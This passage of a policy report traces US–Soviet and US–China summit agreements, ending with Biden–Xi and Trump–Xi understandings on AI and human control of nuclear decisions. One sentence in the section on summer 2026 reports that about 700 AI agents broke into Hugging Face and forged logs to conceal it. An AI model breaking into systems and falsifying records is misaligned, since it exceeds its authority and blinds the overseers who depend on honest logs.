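On 4 March the United States tabled a draft treaty that started from the Reykjavik numbers. The final terms went well beyond them. In April Shultz pressed Gorbachev to include shorter-range missiles, particularly the new SS-23, whose range Soviet officials put at only 400 kilometres. Gorbachev agreed to give it up, which angered many of his officers. By July both sides had agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, anywhere in the world. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987.

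Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors checked the declared stocks, watched the destruction and could visit sites at short notice. The United States could also monitor the gates of a Soviet missile factory continuously for up to 13 years. The treaty lasted until 2 August 2019. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the United States had first accused Russia in July 2014 of breaking it.

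The Reykjavik summit produced the numbers in the first American draft and a Soviet acceptance, in principle, of inspections on Soviet soil. It was only partly responsible for what followed. American missiles had been arriving in Europe since 1983, which gave Moscow a reason to bargain whether or not the leaders met. The Politburo's stated reasons for separating the issues were mostly about public opinion. Savranskaya and Blanton report that by 30 October 1986 Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's terms for SDI research, too late to save the larger deal.

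### Beijing, November 2014

Obama and Xi reached an understanding on technology tariffs during APEC week in Beijing, and their defence ministries agreed two memoranda on avoiding military accidents.

**Technology tariffs.** The 1996 Information Technology Agreement (ITA) commits some members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to charge no tariffs on a list of technology products. Nobody had updated the list by 2012, when negotiations to extend it began. The talks came to include 54 participants but stopped in November 2013. China had tried to keep a broad range of products off the list to protect industries such as semiconductors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President Obama's November 2014 Visit to China*. Each government blamed the other, The Diplomat's *China-U.S. Clash Kills IT Trade Agreement* (2013) reported. The US trade representative called China's lack of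 ambition disappointing, and China's commerce minister called the United States "irresponsible" for setting the bar too high.

Obama had made the deal a priority since meeting Xi at the Sunnylands estate in California in June 2013, and officials from the two countries kept negotiating in Beijing and Geneva. In November 2014 he told the APEC leaders that the two governments had agreed on which products to add. According to the White House's *Supporting Economic Growth at Home and Abroad by Eliminating Trade Barriers*, the additions covered more than 200 tariff lines, the separate entries in a customs schedule. They included new kinds of semiconductor, on which some countries charged tariffs of up to 25 percent.

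The full talks reopened in Geneva the next month and failed within days. In *Statement by WTO Ambassador Michael Punke on the Information Technology Agreement Expansion*, Punke (2014) said that certain members had accepted 99 percent of the US–China list but needed small changes. According to Miles (2014), in *WTO talks on duty-free trade in IT goods collapse*, several participants blamed a deadlock between China and South Korea over liquid-crystal display (LCD) screens. South Korea wanted the screens included, but China refused to go beyond what it had agreed with Washington, so the bilateral deal that was the basis for a wider agreement also became an obstacle to it. Third World Network found the talks in the same position in May 2015.

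The participants finally agreed on 201 products in July 2015 and concluded the deal in Nairobi that December. The WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* (2016) estimates yearly trade in those products at $1.3 trillion, nearly 10 percent of world trade in goods. The participants were to remove their tariffs on them over seven years. Turkey, a member of the original agreement, did not join the new one.

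**Military encounters.** The memoranda began with a suggestion Xi made to Obama at Sunnylands. Officers from the two sides then held five week-long meetings over eight weeks, according to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, a study of military risk in the seas of East Asia.

Under the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014), the two defense ministries would brief each other on major security policies and invite each other to watch exercises. Colonels or their civilian equivalents would meet once a year to review the notifications. Everything in the memorandum is voluntary, and either side can end it by written notice. Neither may disclose a notification's content without the other's consent, so outsiders cannot check how much the two armed forces share.

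The other memorandum set rules for encounters between warships and between military aircraft. The version the presidents announced covered only surface ships in detail, and the White House's *President Obama's Visit to China* (2014) named an annex on encounters in the air as the next priority. The ministries added rules for aircraft in September 2015, according to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015). Obama and Xi also agreed in 2015 to work out similar norms for their coast guards, but none existed six years later.

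China-US Focus' *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) predicted within a week of the summit that the rules would not prevent some future incidents, because they did not address the underlying disagreement. That August, a Chinese fighter had intercepted an American patrol aircraft over the South China Sea in a way that Washington called dangerous. Washington regards such patrols as lawful, but Beijing objects to foreign surveillance close to its coast, and rules on keeping a safe distance do not settle whether the American aircraft should be there.

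The Pentagon's figures support the prediction, at least for the later years. The Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR Fact Sheet* (2023) counted over 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023. According to the 315th Airlift Wing, Ely Ratner, the Pentagon official responsible for the region, said this was more than in the whole previous decade. In some cases Chinese fighters came within ten feet. The count depends on the US government's own judgement of which intercepts were coercive and risky. The comparison also cannot show whether the memorandum helped at first, because the earlier decade includes years both before and after 2014.

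### Washington, September 2015

American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans, and Beijing denied involvement. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with such thefts. Beijing responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. As Xi's state visit approached, American officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions, and Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate first.

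The result was a carefully limited, one-sentence promise that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage, in the White House wording quoted in Defense Daily's *U.S., China Agree Not To Support Cyber Theft Of Intellectual Property*. The promise did not cover spying on governments and armed forces. The word "knowingly" gave a government some cover if its hackers also worked for private clients. Beijing included the same promise in its own list of results. The two governments also agreed to cooperate against cybercrime, but they had published no more detailed documents by mid-October, according to Conventus Law (2015), a legal news service.

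In November 2015, G20 leaders meeting in Antalya, Turkey, adopted nearly the same sentence for all countries. This turned a two-country promise into a general, though still non-binding, norm and gave other governments a text to cite when they complained to Beijing.

The best-known evidence on compliance is a count of intrusions that the American security company FireEye published in June 2016. It covered 72 groups that FireEye believed to be based in China or to serve Chinese state interests. FireEye had found 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them into networks in the United States. The number of networks where the groups were active each month fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

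Much of that drop came too early to be compliance. FireEye dated the decline from mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's visit, and attributed it to several things, including Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military and the American charges and public exposure. FireEye could also count only discovered intrusions, and it had to infer who was behind each one from the tools and targets. If the hackers had become fewer but more skilful, the count would have fallen faster than the theft.

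American officials later concluded that the theft had not stopped. The US trade representative found in March 2018 that China was still supporting intrusions into American companies' networks. That December the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and the firms that run their computer systems. American officials said this broke the 2015 promise, and Beijing rejected the accusation.

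Not every later report of Chinese hacking bears on the 2015 commitment. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes Volt Typhoon, a campaign that penetrated critical infrastructure in the United States. The US government regards this as preparation for a conflict. It may be more dangerous than stealing a design, but the 2015 commitment does not forbid it.

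### Bali, November 2022

Biden and Xi met on 14 November 2022, the day before the G20 summit opened, largely to restore lapsed contacts. In August, Beijing had cancelled or suspended several sets of official talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. These included the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, where the two sides were supposed to hold their yearly review of the 2014 notification memorandum.

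The presidents issued no joint statement. According to the White House readout, they repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement from Geneva that a nuclear war should never be fought and can never be won, and opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Beijing's written account left this out. Even if both leaders said this, neither made a commitment that others could verify, and Russia, the country making the threats, was not at the meeting.

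They also agreed that senior officials should resume regular contact. US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen met the Chinese vice-premier Liu He in January 2023, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due in Beijing in early February. Then a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington called it a surveillance craft, while Beijing called it a civilian airship blown off course. Blinken postponed his trip on 3 February, and an American fighter shot the balloon down the next day.

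Blinken reached Beijing in June, but the military channels stayed largely closed. That autumn, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Chinese commanders were still not accepting an American admiral's requests to talk. The two presidents' instruction at Bali was not enough to keep officials talking through the first crisis. It may have made the recovery quicker, though nobody can know how long the freeze would have lasted without it.

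### What the successes shared

The missile treaty and the tariff deal are the clearest successes, and in both, officials had done years of technical work before the leaders decided. INF negotiators had been arguing since 1981 over which weapons to count and in which regions. Trade officials had been going through products since 2012. The leaders could therefore answer specific questions, such as how many warheads could stay in Asia. Officers wrote the military memoranda in eight weeks, so preparation did not have to take years. At Bali the presidents had no comparable draft to approve.

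The promises that lasted were also narrow enough for someone to recognise a breach. The INF treaty defined the missiles it covered by range and listed where they were. The Geneva pledge not to seek superiority contained nothing an inspector could check. A breach of a tariff promise is even easier to recognise, because an importer charged a duty that should be zero knows at once. A victim of hacking, by contrast, may not find the intrusion for months and may never be sure who ordered it.

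A dispute can go unresolved even when the breach is visible. American pilots can see a Chinese fighter ten feet away, and the Pentagon has film of such encounters, but the memorandum on notification leaves disagreements to consultation between the two sides, and Beijing can decline to consult. The INF treaty had a standing commission for compliance disputes and inspectors with a right of entry. It still ended over Russia's alleged violation, although only after both sides had destroyed the missiles the treaty was written to remove.

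Preparation may be a sign that both governments already want an agreement. In that case it would accompany success without causing it, much as Druckman and Wallensteen found that wars lead to summits. The four cases are also all well-known meetings, which leaves out disputes that officials settled without a summit and many that leaders discussed to no effect. Other cases would give a different picture. Trump's relief for the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019, for example, came quickly and from the president himself.

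A fair test would compare the same dispute with and without the leaders' involvement. The tariff talks come closest to this, because they failed in 2013 and restarted in 2014 after the presidents announced an understanding covering largely the same kinds of goods. But Obama had already raised the issue with Xi before the 2013 failure, and China, as host of APEC in 2014, had its own reason to want a success that week.

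## What did Biden and Xi agree on AI in 2023 and 2024?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on two things about AI. At Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed that their officials should hold talks on it, and the officials met once, in Geneva, before the leaders' next summit. At Lima a year after Woodside, the leaders affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments never issued a joint statement on AI, so the strongest evidence of agreement is wording that both published separately.

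### Woodside, November 2023

Four days before the Woodside meeting, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* that, according to two unnamed sources, the presidents were about to pledge not to use AI in weapons such as drones or in the control of nuclear warheads.

The presidents announced no such pledge when they met on 15 November, during APEC week in nearby San Francisco. Biden told reporters only that experts from the two countries would "discuss risk and safety issues associated with artificial intelligence", according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023).

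The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers AI in one sentence, which reports that both leaders saw a need for government talks to deal with the "risks of advanced AI systems" and make the technology safer. The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among areas for cooperation, next to a working group on drugs. It does not mention AI risk or safety, but it does report Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were holding back China's technology.

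The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, called the AI result modest and the Chinese version of it vaguer than the American one. Both governments confirmed that they would hold talks, but only the US government stated that the talks would be about risk.

Neither president explained why the expected pledge was missing. The two governments were probably never close to agreeing on a ban. Breaking Defense reported no sign that either would accept a binding limit on its use of AI, and an American president arguably could not promise one without Congress. Matt Murray, the US ambassador to APEC, said beforehand that he did not expect an "agreement" on AI.

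A pledge on drones would also have depended on what counted as an autonomous weapon. Beijing tends to use the term only for systems that run without human oversight and that nobody can switch off after launch, so it could support a ban and still keep nearly every weapon an army might want to build. Washington preferred voluntary norms, which would leave it similar freedom.

Keeping AI out of nuclear command, the systems and procedures through which leaders order a launch, looked easier to agree on. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to it. But the United States had just dropped the subject from its own declaration on responsible military use of AI. The original version, which the State Department published in February 2023, repeated a commitment by the United States, Britain and France to keep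 people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Two days before the Woodside meeting, Bonnie Jenkins, the American ambassador for arms control, said her government had deleted the passage so that it would not stop other countries from signing up. Forty-five countries had signed by then, not including China.

The newspaper report may still have been right that the two sides were discussing a nuclear pledge. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the sentence the presidents eventually agreed on at Lima took more than a year to negotiate. If he remembers the dates correctly, the negotiation had begun by the time of Woodside but was not finished.

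### Geneva, May 2024

The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after the presidents called for them. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Officials from the Commerce Department, which runs export controls, also attended. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), issued the day before the talks, described their purpose as exchanging views on how each government understood the risks of advanced AI.

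Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The Chinese account, translated by the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, lists officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

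Geopolitechs interpreted these choices as a sign that the two governments had different aims. China's arms control department, which normally handles AI governance negotiations, did not lead the Chinese delegation. Beijing seemed to treat the meeting as part of managing its relations with Washington, as it did climate talks, while Washington sent technology and security specialists for a professional exchange about risk.

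The Americans wanted to rank the dangers of military AI and compare how each country tested its systems, according to The Washington Times (2024). They also hoped China would commit to keeping people in charge of nuclear command. They would not discuss chips. TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024) reported that American officials stressed before the meeting that Washington's policies were not up for negotiation. Chhabra repeated this in June, saying the talks were not a place to bargain over "technology protection measures".

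Washington had ruled out trading chip controls for concessions on AI safety, but the Chinese delegation brought up chips anyway. According to the Chinese government's account, the delegation sternly protested American restrictions on AI and called for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing the technology. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing also hoped to gain insight and influence from such discussions and to look like a responsible power. A deal on chips might have interested Beijing, and Washington had little else to offer in return for concessions on safety.

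The governments published separate accounts, and both called the exchange constructive. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), issued the day after the meeting, says the Americans "raised concerns over the misuse of AI", including by China. Geopolitechs took this to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. The Chinese account does not mention this accusation, and the American one does not mention China's protest about restrictions. Beijing reported that both sides saw opportunities and risks in AI and would continue to carry out what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco.

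Four people who attended the meeting later told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The only participant the newspaper names, Daniel Remler, worked for the State Department, so this may be mainly an American view of the meeting. Sullivan concedes that the meeting produced no significant results, but writes that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work.

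The Geopolitechs commentator had found a similar divide among experts. Most Chinese experts were more concerned about China's right to develop AI and how far American export controls and sanctions would go. Some also believed that China already regulated AI more strictly than the United States did. Chinese companies had to watermark AI output, use lawful training data and submit to safety evaluations, while the United States relied largely on companies' voluntary commitments. American experts wanted to know whether China took the most catastrophic dangers, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons, seriously.

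It is unclear whether the delegations discussed nuclear weapons at Geneva. The Washington Times reported that China rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces there, but according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024), the talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. Chhabra said publicly in June that China disagreed with the American position, but Chinese officials could have told him so elsewhere.

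The two governments intended to hold a second round of AI talks, but none followed. When Sullivan visited Beijing in late August 2024, the two sides agreed to hold one "at an appropriate time", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). Neither side named a date. In the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), Sullivan said they had discussed "work towards another round". He also described a "vigorous give-and-take" over technology restrictions, on which the two governments did not agree.

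Biden left office in January 2025 without a second round of the Geneva talks. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue them, but that it took a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI and did not seem particularly interested. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the talks also lapsed because diplomats and White House staff ran them, and no agency with technical expertise and authority over advanced models was there to keep them going when those officials left.

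This may explain why the channel lapsed in 2025, but not why the officials who had set it up did not use it again in the eight months after Geneva. The dispute over chips and the approaching American election are more likely reasons for that delay, though this is only an inference from the timing. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks for two years after Geneva, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

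### Lima, November 2024

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi held their last meeting of Biden's presidency at Xi's hotel in Lima, during the APEC summit. They issued no joint statement, but the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) overlap considerably on AI.

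| Subject | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Xi and Biden stressed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| AI cooperation | They affirmed the need to improve international cooperation and promote "AI for good for all" | They affirmed the need to enhance international cooperation and promote "AI for good for all" |
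| AI risk and safety | They affirmed the need to "address the risks of AI systems" and improve AI safety | No mention |
| Military AI | They stressed the need to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | No mention |

The nuclear wording in the two Lima readouts is the same except for the opening verb. This was an advance on Bali two years earlier, when the White House reported a shared statement on nuclear war but Beijing's written account left it out. The Lima result is a pair of matching readouts, though Sullivan has since called it a joint statement.

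The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention artificial intelligence. Both governments put it in a passage about AI, so the connection is only implied. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, made it explicit in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), reporting that the leaders called for human control "instead of AI". The presidents only affirmed or stressed a need, and neither announced a rule for his own forces.

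### Why Beijing accepted the sentence

China had passed up several chances to endorse something similar. According to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the United States had pledged in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for any use of nuclear weapons, but China's military had not (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, invited China and Russia to make the same pledge, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*.

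That September, about 60 of the 100 countries at a Seoul summit on military AI adopted a non-binding "blueprint for action", but China did not sign. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported that the blueprint called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons.

Two months later Xi agreed to the Lima sentence. A reporter asked Sullivan that day how Beijing's position had changed, and he replied that he could not speak to Chinese decision-making. When pressed, he said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). The Chinese readout contains no explanation either.

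After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in 2026 that Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. He added that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a separate understanding with Washington would open a visible gap between Beijing and Moscow. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American initiative to limit a capability. These reasons explain China's delay better than its change of mind.

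Narrower wording may have made the Lima sentence easier for China to accept. The Seoul text covered "all actions" connected with using nuclear weapons, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision, so China could agree to it without saying anything about how it uses AI in the rest of its nuclear system. China may also have had no objection to the Seoul blueprint's nuclear clause itself. The blueprint dealt with military AI in general, and Tong Zhao had told Breaking Defense that Beijing often resists promises of "responsible" practice because it considers the word political.

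AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima agreement. By Sullivan's account, however, the negotiation had started months before those talks, which would make them at most one stage of it.

### What the words cover and leave out

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and a launch involves many steps before and after that decision. Suppose AI software analysing radar and satellite data reports an incoming attack, and another program proposes targets for a reply. The president has ten minutes to decide and approves the strike. Both governments could call this human control because a person made the decision, even if the warning was false and the president had no time to check it.

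The American, British and French commitment of 2022 goes further than what Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, because it covers "informing" a decision to use nuclear weapons as well as "executing" it. Three weeks after the Lima meeting, experts from the five countries that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including China, considered the same issue in Geneva. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* lists human control among the principles they discussed, and extends it to assessing the information that AI systems give decision-makers. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) These principles did not bind any government.

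AI can sift sensor data to find the mobile missiles and submarines that a country relies on to survive a first strike and retaliate. The Washington Times cited testimony to a congressional commission that this could undermine deterrence, and noted that Chinese military writers have worried about their own forces for the same reason. A government could build such a tracking system and still leave every launch decision to a person.

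The sentence does not define human control. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which can launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead and reportedly remains in use in Russia. Someone has to switch it on, so a government with a similar system could argue that a person had made the decision in advance, and neither readout rules out that argument.

The Lima sentence does not mention drones, which featured in the reports before Woodside. The closest either government came to addressing conventional weapons was the White House's line about prudent and responsible development, which prohibits nothing and which Beijing did not publish. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent reported an agreement on military decisions that would partly cover conventional weapons if both governments confirmed it.

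### Was it worth having?

Supporters present the Lima agreement as a breakthrough. Nover, in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called it "a big victory" for Biden because the two countries had agreed for the first time that people would make decisions about using nuclear weapons. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times it was a "breaking of the seal" that showed the two governments could do something on AI. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the Asia Society still counted it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments.

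The argument against the agreement's importance is that neither president gave anything up. The United States had already pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a presidential memorandum had barred AI from those decisions a month before the meeting. Sullivan acknowledged in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and Scharre had called strict human control "a low bar to clear" even before the Geneva talks. On this view, the agreement is weak evidence of either government's intentions because neither planned to do what it rules out.

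Endorsing the statement had a diplomatic downside for Beijing. If Sullivan is right about Russia, Xi joined Washington in backing a principle that his closest major partner had resisted. The statement is therefore some evidence that China will accept a shared rule on AI even when the United States proposes it. It is weak evidence of how either military uses AI, because outsiders cannot observe that use.

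It is also discouraging that the two governments needed more than a year to agree on one sentence about a danger that neither considered imminent. They had not begun to address AI in warning or targeting systems, where both have reasons to use it. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, regards a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems as unrealistic. In May 2026, according to a summary by AI Safety in China, he suggested that Washington and Beijing build on the Lima agreement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia, and by working out more detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks.

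## What have Trump and Xi agreed on AI since 2025?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have made only two agreements on AI that appear in both governments' written accounts. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a third agreement, on keeping people involved in military decisions, but neither government included it in the statements released after the talks.

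The table separates what each government published after the four meetings from what officials only said aloud.

| Meeting | American text | Chinese text | Only spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busan, 30 October 2025 | No agreement on AI | Xi names AI as one field with good prospects for cooperation | Trump: China cannot have the most advanced American AI chips |
| Beijing, 14–15 May 2026 | Nothing on AI | Nothing on AI in the account of the talks | Bessent: the "two AI superpowers" will start talking. Chinese spokesman, four days after the visit: the leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI |
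| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a channel for "SI incidents", and agreement to use the name "super intelligence" | An "AI Dialogue", a channel for AI incidents, and a planned memorandum on military crisis communication | Trump: no "brakes" on American AI. Xi: AI development must stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Nothing on human control of military AI | Xi calls for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control | Bessent: no major military operation without a human involved. Trump: "joint guardrails" to come |

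### Busan, October 2025

The Busan meeting was about a trade truce, and AI was a minor topic. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi saw good prospects for cooperation in several fields, including AI and the fight against telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The White House's list of results covered matters such as tariffs, fentanyl, soybeans and rare earths, and contained no agreement on AI.

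Trump's remarks about AI that week concerned chips. In a television interview broadcast three days after the meeting, he said the United States would not let China have its most advanced processors, Ryan General reported in *Trump again claims Xi told him China won't act on Taiwan*. The talks on AI risk that Biden's officials had begun in Geneva stayed dormant.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump arrived in Beijing hoping for deals on agriculture, aviation and AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says made 'fantastic trade deals' with Xi* (2026). But AI does not appear in the White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), or in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of the talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), where Xi proposed more cooperation on trade, health, agriculture,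 tourism and law enforcement. The next day, Foreign Minister Wang Yi answered seven questions on the summit without mentioning AI.

The evidence that the leaders agreed on AI talks in May therefore comes from two officials' statements. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi were discussing "guardrails" for AI and that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". When a Chinese state television reporter asked about this on 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the two leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) presented this as confirmation of Bessent's account.

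The two governments agreed to talk about AI. Only the American official mentioned guardrails, while Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. Neither man named a date, an agenda or a lead ministry. Neither government included the dialogue in a list of summit results until four months later.

### What "constructive strategic stability" means

At Beijing, both governments agreed in writing to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that could affect how they handle AI. In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither nuclear power could gain by striking first. Xi gave the phrase a much wider meaning, saying it called for cooperation as the mainstay of the relationship, competition "within proper limits", manageable differences and an expectation of peace. It would guide relations for "the next three years and beyond", roughly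 the rest of Trump's term and some time after it.

Wang Yi went further in *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He said the two countries must respect each other's social systems, core interests and "right to development". The White House wrote only that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity".

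Analysts disagree about how much Washington conceded by adopting the phrase "strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts line by line in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (2026) and concluded that they had agreed on the wording but not on what it meant. In her view, Washington wanted enough calm to deliver commercial gains, while Beijing wanted to change the vocabulary of the relationship and get Washington to treat China's core interests, above all Taiwan, more cautiously. She added that the new Board of Trade would probably handle uncontroversial goods and leave out the hardest subjects, including AI and advanced semiconductors.

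The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks the Trump administration was reacting to Xi's framing and adopting it, but could not tell whether Washington had also committed to holding back new tariffs, export controls and arms sales to Taiwan (*Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026). The conservative Heritage Foundation thinks the summit left strategic competition unchanged and that later meetings will probably limit risks and test commitments (*Predictability Without Breakthrough*, 2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged that the truce gave China time and space (*Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, 2026).

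Events since May favour the narrower readings of "proper limits" on competition. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued new rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, which would have broken any freeze on technology restrictions. Beijing objected, but the two presidents still met three days later and spoke of stability. The phrase seems to commit them to keep meeting, which is useful for AI talks but does not define what either government may do.

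Opinions on the AI side of the Beijing visit were also split. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and thought the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published by Stanford's DigiChina project, specialists in US–China science and technology described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

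### The summer before Washington

The AI dialogue had still not met by early September. That month, Laurie Chen of Reuters reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) that the two governments were preparing for it, citing two people briefed on the plans. The sources expected talks in the middle of the month, about a week before Xi's visit. These would be the first official talks between the two countries on AI alone since Trump returned to office. A Treasury spokesperson said only that the two sides "may meet in October".

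AI agents had given both governments a practical reason to hurry. In late August, OpenAI and security researchers disclosed that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July and forged logs to hide what they had done. Around the same time, China's internet regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks". The Chinese delegation had reportedly dismissed such worries in Geneva in 2024.

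According to one of Chen's sources, Washington had several items for the agenda:

- It wanted the two countries to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks that AI systems direct.
- It had floated the idea that American and Chinese AI companies should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks.
- It worried about a future Chinese model with the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic.
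- It wanted to complain about distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on the output of a more expensive one. In June Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this with an Anthropic model.

The first two items are requests for cooperation. The distillation item is an accusation, and the worry about a Chinese Mythos is close to one, since Washington was asking Beijing to restrain a capability that an American company already had. A blog affiliated with Chinese state media had earlier argued that any limits on the strongest models should apply equally to both countries. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that the Chinese side also doubted whether the United States regulated its own advanced models enough.

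The proposal that companies police themselves suited an administration that opposes regulation. It would be harder to carry out in an agreement between the two countries, because neither government could promise what private companies would report.

Some of the preparation took place through unofficial contacts. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who helps run a US–China dialogue between private experts, sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals, according to one source. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, wrote that both sides had discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in late August at a "Track 1.5" meeting, which includes both officials and outsiders. Experts at such meetings can test an idea without committing a government to it.

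The planned negotiators also differed from the diplomats and White House staff who had run the Geneva talks. Bessent was to lead for the United States. For China, the sources mentioned Vice-Premier He Lifeng, already Bessent's counterpart in the trade talks, or Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Communist Party's top committee who coordinates technology policy. Bessent and He have far more authority than the officials who met in 2024. Neither runs a ministry with technical expertise in AI, though one source thought Kratsios and the Chinese science minister, Yin Hejun, might attend.

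Chinese officials repeatedly told their American counterparts that the AI talks mattered to them, and they regarded the talks as a major deliverable of the summit. That helps explain why AI appeared in the written results in September after both governments had left it out in May.

### What the leaders agreed in Washington

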